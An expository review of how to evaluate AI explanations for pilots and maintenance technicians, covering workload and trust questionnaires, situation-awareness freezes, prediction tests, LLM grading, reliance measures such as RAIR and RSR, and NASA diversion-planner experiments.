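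There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The good explanations averaged 42.75, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 40, so the volunteers probably answered an earlier version with nine items. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. An aviation evaluator has the harder problem of detecting a fluent, detailed explanation that gives the wrong reason, and this test provides no evidence that satisfaction ratings would do so.

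Most of the statements also concern how the system works in general, but a captain needs to know why it recommends B today. An evaluator would have to reword the statements and test the new version.

The **NASA Task Load Index** (NASA-TLX) measures workload. Operators rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100, either during the task or just after it. In the original version, they also compare the aspects in pairs and choose the one that matters more to their idea of workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight. Here is an invented result for one pilot:

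| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. The "raw" score is the plain average, 300 ÷ 6 = 50. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), researchers often skip the weights, sometimes to save time. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 comparisons and found the raw version more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Either version is acceptable, but as the example shows, a raw score from one study isn't comparable with a weighted score from another.

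Hart, who helped create the index, also notes that there is no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high. If an explanation raises the average from 50 to 56, the evaluator knows that it adds workload but not whether it adds too much. The separate ratings are often more useful than the average. A rise in time pressure suggests that the text is too long or comes at a bad moment, and a rise in frustration might come from poor wording.

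### Why feeling sure is not the same as understanding

In the work-card experiment, technicians' ratings didn't match their comprehension scores. A manufacturer that relied on the ratings alone would have chosen the more popular layout, although it didn't improve comprehension. It would also have seen no reason to rewrite the difficult cards in Simplified English, which made them easier to understand.

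People judge their understanding by whether they have an interpretation that makes sense to them. A pilot who mistakes an arrow for a forecast has such an interpretation, and so has no reason to report a problem. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Asking people to spell out their understanding can correct this, so evaluators have good reason to ask operators to explain the advice in their own words before they rate it.

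Much of the research on explanations still depends on self-report. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 user studies and sorted their measures of explanations into six categories. Five consisted mainly of questionnaires and other self-reports. The sixth covered behaviour, such as clicks on an explanation and time spent looking at it. Only one of the 100 studies examined whether similar cases received consistent explanations, and it concerned searches for novels.

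### Comprehension questions

Questions with known answers test understanding better than ratings do. For the oil-loss text, an evaluator might ask which engine is losing oil, when the crew has to decide, and how much oil will be left at B.

A pilot can answer all of these by copying numbers from the screen, so the test also needs questions that require reasoning. One might be, "It is 14:10 and the loss has slowed to 1.2 quarts per hour. Does the advice still hold?" According to the text, the crew should review the advice if the loss is below 1.4, so the right answer is that they should reconsider. Another might be, "How sure is the system that the gauge is correct?" The system has only one sensor, so a pilot who answers "very sure" has inferred more certainty than the text supports.

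Evaluators can also ask operators to explain the advice in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues score these answers by splitting an expert's explanation into separate statements and counting how many the operator's version contains. If the expert's version of the oil case has six statements and the pilot gives four, the score is 67%. The score is the same whether the pilot leaves out the sensor note and the length of the delay or the deadline and the name of the airport. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance which mistakes could endanger a flight and report those separately.

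It also helps to ask readers how confident they are in each answer, because a pilot who is confidently wrong is less likely to check than one who is unsure.

### Freezing the simulator

Crews need to understand the situation as well as the text of an explanation. The best-known test of whether they understand the situation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. The experimenter stops the simulator without warning, blanks the displays, and asks the pilot questions about the situation before resuming the simulation. The evaluator compares the pilot's answers with what the simulator recorded when it stopped.

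The questions cover the three parts of situation awareness:

- What is happening? "How much oil does Engine 1 have?"
- What does it mean? "Can you reach the destination above the oil limit?"
- What will happen next? "When will the engine reach the limit?"

The evaluator sets a tolerance for each answer, such as half a quart or five minutes, and reports the percentage of correct answers to each question. A good explanation should mostly improve answers to the second and third questions, because the gauge already shows the quantity. If only answers to the first question improve, the explanation is just repeating the gauge reading.

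Freezes have drawbacks. They interrupt the flight, give pilots a pause they wouldn't get in a real emergency, and teach them what to watch for. They also depend on memory, so a pilot who knows where to find a number may still fail to recall it. Workload ratings can't replace freezes. Hart found studies in which workload and situation awareness rose together, others in which one rose as the other fell, and others that showed no relation.

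### Predicting what the system will do

Operators who understand why a system made a recommendation should be able to predict what it would recommend if the facts changed. In a prediction test, the evaluator shows them a new case and asks what they think the system would recommend. Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking users how confident they are in their answer and why they chose it.

The formula that Mayne and colleagues used for language models also works for people. If pilots predict 60% of recommendations correctly after seeing only earlier recommendations, and 75% after also seeing the explanations, the gain is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 37.5%.

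The test needs to include cases in which a sensible pilot and the system might disagree. If every case has an obvious answer, pilots can score well by answering with what they would do themselves.

Prediction tests can also expose a false explanation. The earlier text mentioned the crosswind but left out handling costs, so a pilot who understood it perfectly would still predict the wrong airport once the wind dropped. A low score can therefore result from either an unclear text or an unfaithful one. Evaluators can distinguish the two by checking the text against the model's data before they involve any pilots.

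A pilot could score perfectly at predicting the assistant's choices and still make a bad decision, because a pilot can predict that the assistant will choose B without noticing that B is a bad choice.

### Performance in a simulator

Performance tests come closest to the real job. The evaluator can record whether the crew chose a suitable airport, how long they took, how much fuel they had on landing and whether they let the aircraft drift off its altitude while reading. Of the methods here, only performance tests directly measure effectiveness and efficiency as ISO defines them.

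Good performance doesn't prove that someone used or understood the explanation, though. A crew may divert correctly without having looked at it. Zhang, An and colleagues found two studies that used eye trackers to measure how long people looked at explanations, and the same equipment could show whether a pilot read the text at all. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment as evidence that people can control a simulated industrial process well with limited or even incorrect ideas of how it works. Such people may do badly when conditions change, so a simulator test should end with comprehension and prediction questions.

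### Study design when professionals are scarce

Airline pilots and licensed technicians are hard to recruit, so samples are usually small. If 30% of pilots would misread an arrow, there is a 92% chance that at least one pilot in a group of seven will do so. Seven pilots are therefore enough to find most common problems, but not to show that a text is safe. If none of the seven misreads the arrow, the true rate could still be as high as 35%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 pilots this upper limit falls to 14%, and with 60 it falls to 5%.

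Students are easier to recruit than professionals, but they can't replace them on most of these questions. They don't know what a captain would check or which abbreviations professionals know, and they read every sentence because they have no experience to rely on.

Evaluators can get more from a small group by having each person work both with and without the explanation. This removes much of the variation between people, but participants learn from one scenario to the next. After one oil loss, for example, a crew will watch the oil gauge on the next flight. Evaluators therefore need different scenarios of similar difficulty, and should vary both the order and which scenarios come with an explanation. Some learning will remain. Pilots who have seen the system's reasons may remember them when the text is gone, which makes the explanation look less useful than it is.

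The comparison must also isolate the effect of the explanation. If one group has an AI assistant with explanations and the other has no assistant, any benefit could come from the recommendation alone. Both groups should get the same recommendation at the same moment, but only one should get the explanation. Würfel and Flemisch plan to compare crews with and without their system, which will help show whether the system is useful. Measuring the effect of its explanations will take another comparison.

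How realistic a test needs to be depends on what evaluators want to find out. They can use a tablet to check whether pilots know what "limit" refers to, but they need a simulator with radio calls, checklists and a second pilot to check whether pilots can read three sentences while flying with a failing engine. According to Zhang, An and colleagues, a substantial share of studies use static screenshots, prepared texts or mock-ups, which put readers under little pressure. Tests with prepared texts also don't cover the errors that a real text generator would make, because the designers have already checked the texts.

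### A design for pilots

A sound study of the diversion assistant could have two stages. In the first, 60 airline pilots each read the text on a tablet for 20 seconds while doing a simple tracking task. They then say from memory what they would do, by when, and what would change their minds. This stage is inexpensive, and 60 pilots are enough to give a useful upper limit on the rate of dangerous misreadings.

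In the second stage, 24 two-pilot crews each fly four emergencies in a simulator. Every flight includes a recommendation, and two of the four also include an explanation. In both the pair with explanations and the pair without, one recommendation is right and the other is based on an outdated weather report or a faulty reading, so a crew can't do well just by agreeing. The order of the scenarios and which ones include explanations rotate between crews.

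Before the first flight, the evaluators fix one main measure, the share of flights on which the crew chooses an acceptable airport before the deadline. Two training captains judge this from recordings that hide the explanation. When the crew announces its decision, the simulator freezes and the pilots separately answer six questions about the situation. A standard SAGAT freeze comes at an unpredictable moment, but this one waits for the decision because an earlier stop would give the crew extra time to think. The pilots then complete the raw NASA-TLX. The evaluators ask prediction questions only after the last flight, because asking them earlier would teach the crews how the assistant works.

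The two pilots in a crew influence each other, so the study has 24 independent results per condition for each kind of advice, not 48. That is enough to detect a large benefit but probably not a small one.

### A design for technicians

Tests with technicians need a real aircraft or a training rig more than a simulator. In this design, 32 licensed technicians each look for four faults that the evaluators have planted in different systems, so that finding one doesn't help them find the next. The AI tool ranks the likely causes of every fault and, for two of the faults, also explains the ranking. The true cause is third on the list for one fault with an explanation and one without. Every technician has the approved manual, and a departure time is posted on the wall.

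The main measure is whether the technician finds the fault using the correct manual task and revision. The evaluators also count healthy parts removed, manual steps skipped and minutes used. An inspector marks the work without knowing which version of the explanation the technician had. The technicians tested should include novices, experienced staff and people whose first language isn't English, because the work-card experiment suggests that an average can hide differences between readers.

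Evaluators can also test comprehension through shift handovers, when maintenance technicians normally pass unfinished jobs to the next team. They can stop a job halfway, ask the technician for a handover note, and give the note to a colleague who hasn't seen the AI text. If the colleague can tell from the note which cause the tool suggested, why, and what remains to be tested, the first technician probably understood the explanation.

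### Can a language model do the grading?

Studies like these take months, whereas a language model can grade a thousand texts overnight. In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade answers about aircraft maintenance. KEO is a system that turns short aviation incident records into a network of linked facts for a language model to consult.

The test had 133 questions. For 83 of them, the models had to find patterns across many records. The other 50 were closer to a technician's work and had the form "What action could be taken when...?" They came from maintenance logs that pair a problem with the action someone took. Three small language models answered them in three ways: with KEO, with an ordinary text search of the records, and with no search. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, compared each answer with the logged action and scored it from 1 to 5 for correctness,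 completeness, practicality, safety and clarity.

The overall grades for the 50 action questions were:

| Judge | Answering model | KEO | Text search | No search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Gemma 3 | 3.86 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | Phi-4 | 3.96 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o | Mistral Nemo | 3.68 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | 4.18 | 4.37 | 4.24 |
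| Llama 3.3 | Mistral Nemo | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.78 |

Text search did better than KEO in five of the six comparisons. On the 83 pattern questions, which had a different rubric, KEO did better in all six comparisons. Ai and colleagues conclude that the network of facts helps with broad questions and that direct search is better for specific procedures.

The differences in the table are small compared with the noise in the grades. Llama 3.3 graded higher than GPT-4o in all nine pairs, by 0.07 to 0.28 points, so changing the judge affected grades about as much as changing the method. Grades also varied when the team repeated the test. Gemma's answers without a search don't depend on the size of KEO's network, yet their average grade ranged from 3.74 to 3.84 across five network sizes.

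The rubric is sensible, but a model's grade for each item is weaker evidence than the item's name suggests. The correctness grade measures agreement with what someone once did about a similar problem, and the judge had no approved manual to consult. The safety grade is the judge's opinion of the wording, since nobody carried out the action. The practicality grade doesn't take into account whether the hangar has the part or the technician can reach the valve. The clarity grade measures whether the text is clear to a language model, which doesn't get tired, isn't flying an aircraft while it reads, and might not make the mistakes a person would, such as reading an arrow as a forecast.

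Ai and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They cite research showing that such judgements can change with the choice of model, the instructions and the order of the answers, and they call for human evaluation as well. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also far behind today's best models, which would probably grade correctness better. But even with a better model as judge, the evaluation would provide no reading times, workload ratings or use errors, because no operator would have read the text.

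When a language model grades explanations, it can flag texts with a missing deadline, an unexplained abbreviation or advice that conflicts with the manual, so that operators see only the better versions. Before using the grades for anything beyond this screening, evaluators should have operators answer comprehension questions on a sample of the same texts. If technicians misread texts graded 5 for clarity as often as those graded 3, the grade does not predict how well technicians will understand the rest.

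## How is trust measured, and how is justified reliance told from blind reliance?

A crew that understands a recommendation may still follow it when it is wrong. To find out how often this happens, evaluators have to record whether people accept or reject each recommendation and whether the recommendation was correct.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose a diversion assistant picks the right airport four times in five. An explanation that persuades crews to accept every recommendation will raise their trust, but it will also lead them to follow all the wrong ones, including those they would otherwise have caught. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier research mostly tried to maximise acceptance. That made sense when researchers treated the advice as perfect, or when the adviser had something to sell. An airline, however, needs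 good decisions, whether they come from the crew or the assistant.

Crews can do better than the assistant only if its errors have a pattern they can recognise, such as a tendency to use outdated weather reports. If the errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow an assistant that is better than the crew on average, and never follow one that is worse. An explanation therefore helps people reject bad advice only if it includes a sign of the error, such as the time of the weather report.

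People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI model. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. When people were wrong at first and the advice was right, those who saw the highlights switched to the advised answer 39% of the time and the others 30%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Yet the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

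People can even give better ratings to designs that do less to prevent over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think about an explanation before they could accept the advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

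### Trust questionnaires

Like the usability and workload scales, trust questionnaires record opinions. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described the best-known one in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven students of linguistics or English helped them add and remove words, which left 96. Another 120 people rated how closely these words related to trust or distrust, and a further group compared words in pairs. The team then turned clusters of similar words into twelve statements.

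People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the twelve statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive." The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system."

The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) finds that the Trust in Automated Systems Survey meets 6 of 13 guidelines for a sound questionnaire. The survey's creators didn't define trust or report a test of reliability or validity. They tested single words, and it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues' *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* finds that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. Some statements suit aviation poorly. Pilots will rate "I am familiar with the system" higher after a training course, even if the course hasn't made them trust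 the system more.

A more basic problem is that the single score many evaluators calculate assumes trust and distrust are opposites. To get this score, they reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all twelve. Jian and colleagues had concluded from their word ratings that trust and distrust are opposites. But when Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, the answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale.

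A captain with no opinion might answer 4 to everything and score 4.0, while one who thinks highly of the assistant but remains wary of it might answer 6 to everything and score 4.3. The single score hardly distinguishes them, although an airline should probably want the second captain's attitude. Reporting the two scores separately makes the difference clear.

The psychologist Moritz Körber developed the **Trust in Automation questionnaire** with automated driving in mind. Some researchers use the same name for the older scale, but the two are different instruments. Körber's has 19 statements in six groups, which cover trust itself ("I can rely on the system"), the system's reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, the user's familiarity with such systems, the developers' intentions, and the user's general readiness to trust machines. Researchers often use only some of the groups,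 so two "trust" scores may come from different questions. Scores from the group on understanding are hard to interpret in studies of explanations, because an explanation can raise them simply by making people feel informed.

The results of both questionnaires depend on when they are given. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most studies ask about trust only once, at the end. A captain whose trust collapsed after one bad recommendation and then recovered would look the same as one whose trust never changed. In the paper's experiment, 75 people rated their trust after each of 40 memory tasks. Repeated ratings like these would show the collapse. Pilots could hardly give them during an emergency, but they could while watching a recording afterwards.

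### Decide, see the advice, decide again

If the assistant recommends B and the captain chooses B, nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. Many researchers therefore ask for two decisions. The operator first decides without advice, then sees the advice, with or without an explanation, and decides again. The evaluator knows the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the operator and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't reveal whom the operator relied on. If there are only two options, four outcomes remain:

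| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Evaluators can calculate four measures from such data:

- **Agreement** is the share of all final decisions that match the advice.
- **Switching** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
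- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong.

Agreement and switching don't reflect whether the advice was good. A team that reports only these two measures can show that an explanation is persuasive, but not that it is useful. RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

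### An example with sixty fuel pumps

In this invented example, engineers plan to remove 60 fuel pumps, and an AI system recommends leaving them all in place. It is right about the 40 that are healthy and wrong about the 20 that will soon fail. One group of engineers sees only the recommendations, while a similar group sees the same 60 cases with explanations added.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
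| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to good advice (RAIR) | 20 of 40 (0.50) | 30 of 40 (0.75) |
| Held firm against bad advice (RSR) | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 8 of 20 (0.40) |
| Right in the end | 34 of 60 (57%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Switched at all | 26 of 60 (43%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Healthy pumps removed | 20 | 10 |
| Failing pumps left on aircraft | 6 | 12 |

The explanations improve total accuracy. They cut needless removals from 20 to 10, but they also raise the number of failing pumps left on aircraft from 6 to 12. This is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about 1.7 (10 ÷ 6) needless removals. If a failure costs as much as five needless removals, the total cost rises from the equivalent of 50 removals (20 + 6 × 5) to 70 (10 + 12 × 5).

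The same scores could be a good result if the advice were reversed. Suppose the engineers want to keep all 60 pumps, and the AI rightly recommends removing 40 and wrongly recommends removing 20. The explanations would then reduce the number of failing pumps left on aircraft from 20 to 10, but lead to six more needless removals. Interpreting RAIR and RSR therefore requires considering the consequences of each kind of error.

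Total accuracy can also reward blind reliance. Engineers who accepted every recommendation unread would get 40 of 60 right, more than either group. The explanations also made the engineers slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted 50% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, a gap of 20 points. With explanations, they accepted 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right in two-thirds of the disagreements. With the same RAIR and RSR, the explanations would lower accuracy if the AI were right in fewer than about 55% of the disagreements.

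Studies also define over-reliance differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides the switches to bad advice by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which gives 12 of 20 here, or 60%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, divides the same switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 12 of 60, or 20%.

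Real people can be even worse than these engineers at telling good advice from bad. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, before and after seeing an AI suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right and kept the rest, an RSR of 0.54. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, a RAIR of 0.42. They were about as likely to give up a right answer after bad advice (46%) as to correct a wrong one after good advice (42%).

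### Chat or dashboard? A study of drone security

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (August 2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used these measures to compare two ways of presenting explanations. Attackers can interfere with a drone's wireless link, for example by flooding it with traffic or sending false signals. An AI system looks for such attacks in network and flight data, and a person checks its alerts. In this study, people checked the alerts after the incident, so the evidence comes from drone security work rather than decisions in flight.

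The 57 participants all had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper doesn't describe them as drone operators. The team divided them evenly between three conditions:

- The control group saw only the system's verdict on each alert.
- The dashboard group could also see how much each input contributed to the verdict (using SHAP), how inputs affect the verdict in general, and what changes would reverse it. They could also change the inputs themselves and see the new result.
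- The conversation group could ask for the same information in a chat, where the language model Llama 3.1 ran the same tools and summarised the results in prose.

Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, once before using the interface and once after. The system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The team chose cases in which the system's stated confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, so participants couldn't simply follow the confident verdicts. Afterwards, participants took a knowledge test and rated their understanding, the usefulness of the explanations and their trust. The team measured trust with three groups of statements from the Trust in Automation questionnaire.

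| Average score | Control | Dashboard | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switching | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Participants rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). The trust ratings did not reflect the conversation group's low RSR. People in that group who were right at first kept their answer when given a wrong verdict only about one time in nine.

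Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy above the control group's, but anyone who accepted all 20 of the AI's verdicts would have scored 0.70. The conversation group scored almost exactly that, and the dashboard group only slightly higher. The dashboard isn't a safe choice either, because its users stuck to their own judgment about half as often as people who got no explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have made the advice easier to accept without checking the evidence. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that good prose can hide errors, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers propose making users match the AI's claim to a specific trend in the data before they can confirm it. For an engineer asking a chat assistant about a fuel pump, that could mean opening the pressure history before accepting the advice.

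Each person's RSR score rests on at most six alerts, because only six verdicts were wrong and RSR counts only those the participant had judged correctly at first. The team tested for differences across all three groups together, which doesn't establish that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. Their test statistics for reliance also look too large for 57 people whose scores varied so much. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about 10 for RSR, where the paper reports 38, and about 1.4 for RAIR, where it reports 11. The RSR result would still be significant at the lower value, but the RAIR result would not. The fall in self-reliance is therefore better supported than the rise in justified switching.

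### What happens when the decision is hard?

People may rely on AI differently when their mental workload is high. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), measuring workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They recruited 45 people and kept the data from 34.

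Participants looked at blurred or distorted pictures and had six seconds to choose which of four objects each one showed. The picture then appeared again with the AI's answer marked, and they had another six seconds to decide. In half the trials, they also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time. The team used brain signals recorded during the first decision to sort the trials into low and high workload.

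The odds that people would resist wrong advice were about a tenth as high at high workload as at low workload. RAIR didn't change significantly, so people became easier to mislead without benefiting more from good advice. People with AI support were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload pictures, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones. The heatmaps had no significant effect on RAIR or RSR at either workload level.

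Part of the fall in RSR may come from how the team defined it. With four options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. When this happened, the team counted a switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance, but left out cases in which the person kept their own. These trials could therefore only lower RSR, and they were probably more common with the hard pictures, where people made more mistakes.

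The experiment also differed considerably from work in a cockpit. The workload came from the pictures, whereas a pilot's comes largely from flying, talking on the radio and running checklists at the same time. The explanations were heatmaps because the EEG method ruled out reading tasks. Heatmaps are also poor at exposing errors, since they can highlight a sensible part of the picture even when the AI has misidentified the object.

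*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the advice easier to check. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. These findings support giving pilots facts they can check quickly, such as a crosswind figure they can confirm with one radio call.

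### Do the experiments cause the over-reliance they find?

Participants in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in a row with little at stake, and they may stop checking the advice because they are bored. A captain who diverts twice a year is in a very different position, so the results could exaggerate the danger of blind reliance.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and use AI advice to choose the occupation of the person in each. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some saw explanations and some didn't. Every block of five contained one wrong piece of advice, so the team could track over-reliance throughout the study.

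In most conditions, people took less time and agreed with more of the wrong advice as the series went on. In the long sessions, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. We would expect this if the objection were right, but short sessions should then have helped, and they did not clearly do so. Over-reliance still rose in the short sessions with explanations and fell slightly in those without. With so few people in each condition, that difference could be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may have been just as tedious.

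The 2023 paper leaves the question open. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, read the same experiment as a sign of a deeper problem, that ready-made recommendations make it hard for people to stay engaged. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, especially since over-reliance didn't rise in the short sessions without explanations.

Other features of these studies could bias the results in either direction. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, who may lack the knowledge to spot bad advice. Professionals should be better at spotting it. But asking people to decide before they see the advice tends to reduce over-reliance, because they have already formed a view. A real assistant will usually show its recommendation straight away, so a pilot's RSR could be higher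 in an experiment than at work. Experiments also contain far more errors than a certified system should. People who see one wrong answer in five have good reason to keep checking, but they lose that reason if the system is right for months.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a test closer to normal work. An investigator deliberately makes the AI system give bad advice and records who accepts it. In aviation, this belongs in a simulator or on a training rig, never on an aircraft in service. Airline pilots already return to the simulator for regular checks, so an airline could include one false recommendation among several good ones at each visit. The errors would be months apart, and over a year the airline would learn how many crews catch them.

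## Do explanations help pilots decide?

Most reliance experiments use lay people, but researchers have also tested several dozen pilots on one decision, where to divert a flight. Pilots in NASA's studies read short written reasons, while the later German experiment showed the reasons as colours in a table, which makes it better evidence about AI advice in general than about written explanations.

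Diversion decisions are a good test of explanations because experienced crews can get them badly wrong. *Resilience Through Appropriation*, by Zhang, Storath and colleagues, gives the example of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover. Its landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

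### NASA's diversion planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner finds routes and runways for an aircraft in trouble and estimates the risk of each. The estimate accounts for the distance, terrain and weather along the route, the approach, and the wind and runway at the landing site. In an early simulator study, many pilots preferred a long runway even when a shorter one had better weather. Those who chose badly for this reason tended to crash. The researchers suspected that these pilots would have chosen differently if they had seen the risk.

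Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, therefore tested three versions of the display with 12 commercial pilots:

- The first gave only facts, such as the weather report, the runway length and a map of the route.
- The second added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 34%. (The other 66% is mostly the chance of having to go around and try again, not of crashing.)
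- The third also rated each stage of the flight and gave a reason, such as "The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

The pilots ranked five possible diversions in each of six scenarios, two with each version. The scenarios were presented on slides, with no strict time limit. In three, the pilots had the same relevant information as the planner. In the other three, they had important information that the planner lacked, for example that a passenger was seriously ill. The planner's ranking didn't account for hospitals, so a good pilot should have ranked the diversions differently.

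The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Scenarios | Facts only | With chance of landing | With chance and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked something important | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the planner was well informed, the number alone brought pilots closer to its ranking, and the reasons had no further effect. When the planner lacked some information, pilots moved closer to its ranking only after reading the reasons, which Ho and colleagues suggest may have been too convincing. Neither pattern was statistically significant with 12 pilots, and moving closer may not always have been a mistake, since a planner that leaves out hospitals can still be correct about the wind. Still, the second row is discouraging, and it is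 the only evidence from NASA's studies on how written reasons affect pilots when the advice is poor.

All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and they trusted the planner significantly more with it than with facts alone. One said the reasons had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed. Workload didn't differ significantly between the versions, though it was lowest with the number alone, perhaps because pilots relied on the number and looked less closely at everything else.

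NASA and its partners reported a second, more realistic experiment in 2016. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe 12 airline pilots who played the part of a future ground operator. In each of six scenarios, the pilot had to find somewhere to land for six aircraft under time pressure. A newer tool, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, recommended a runway for each aircraft using the older planner's method. It showed the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the chance of landing, or the recommendation with both the chance and the reasons. The pilots weren't flying, so their workload came from handling many aircraft at once.

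For half of the aircraft, the best available runway was a safe choice, with at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt. For the other half, the best runway had only a 40% to 65% chance. The team logged whether pilots checked the weather broadcast or charts for the recommended airport, and whether they looked into any other airport.

| What pilots did | Recommendation only | With chance of landing, with or without reasons |
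| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked the recommended airport, low risk | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the recommended airport, high risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high risk | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots who saw that the risk was low did about half as much checking. When they saw that it was high, they kept looking for a better runway, although they checked the planner's figures less often than when they weren't shown the risk. They seem to have trusted the planner to estimate the risk but not to find the best runway.

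Pilots checked and explored about as much with the number alone as with the number and the written reasons, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in those decisions. The display also did not clearly change what pilots chose. They followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition. Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that acceptance rose with transparency, but the effect was not significant in their test (p > 0.10).

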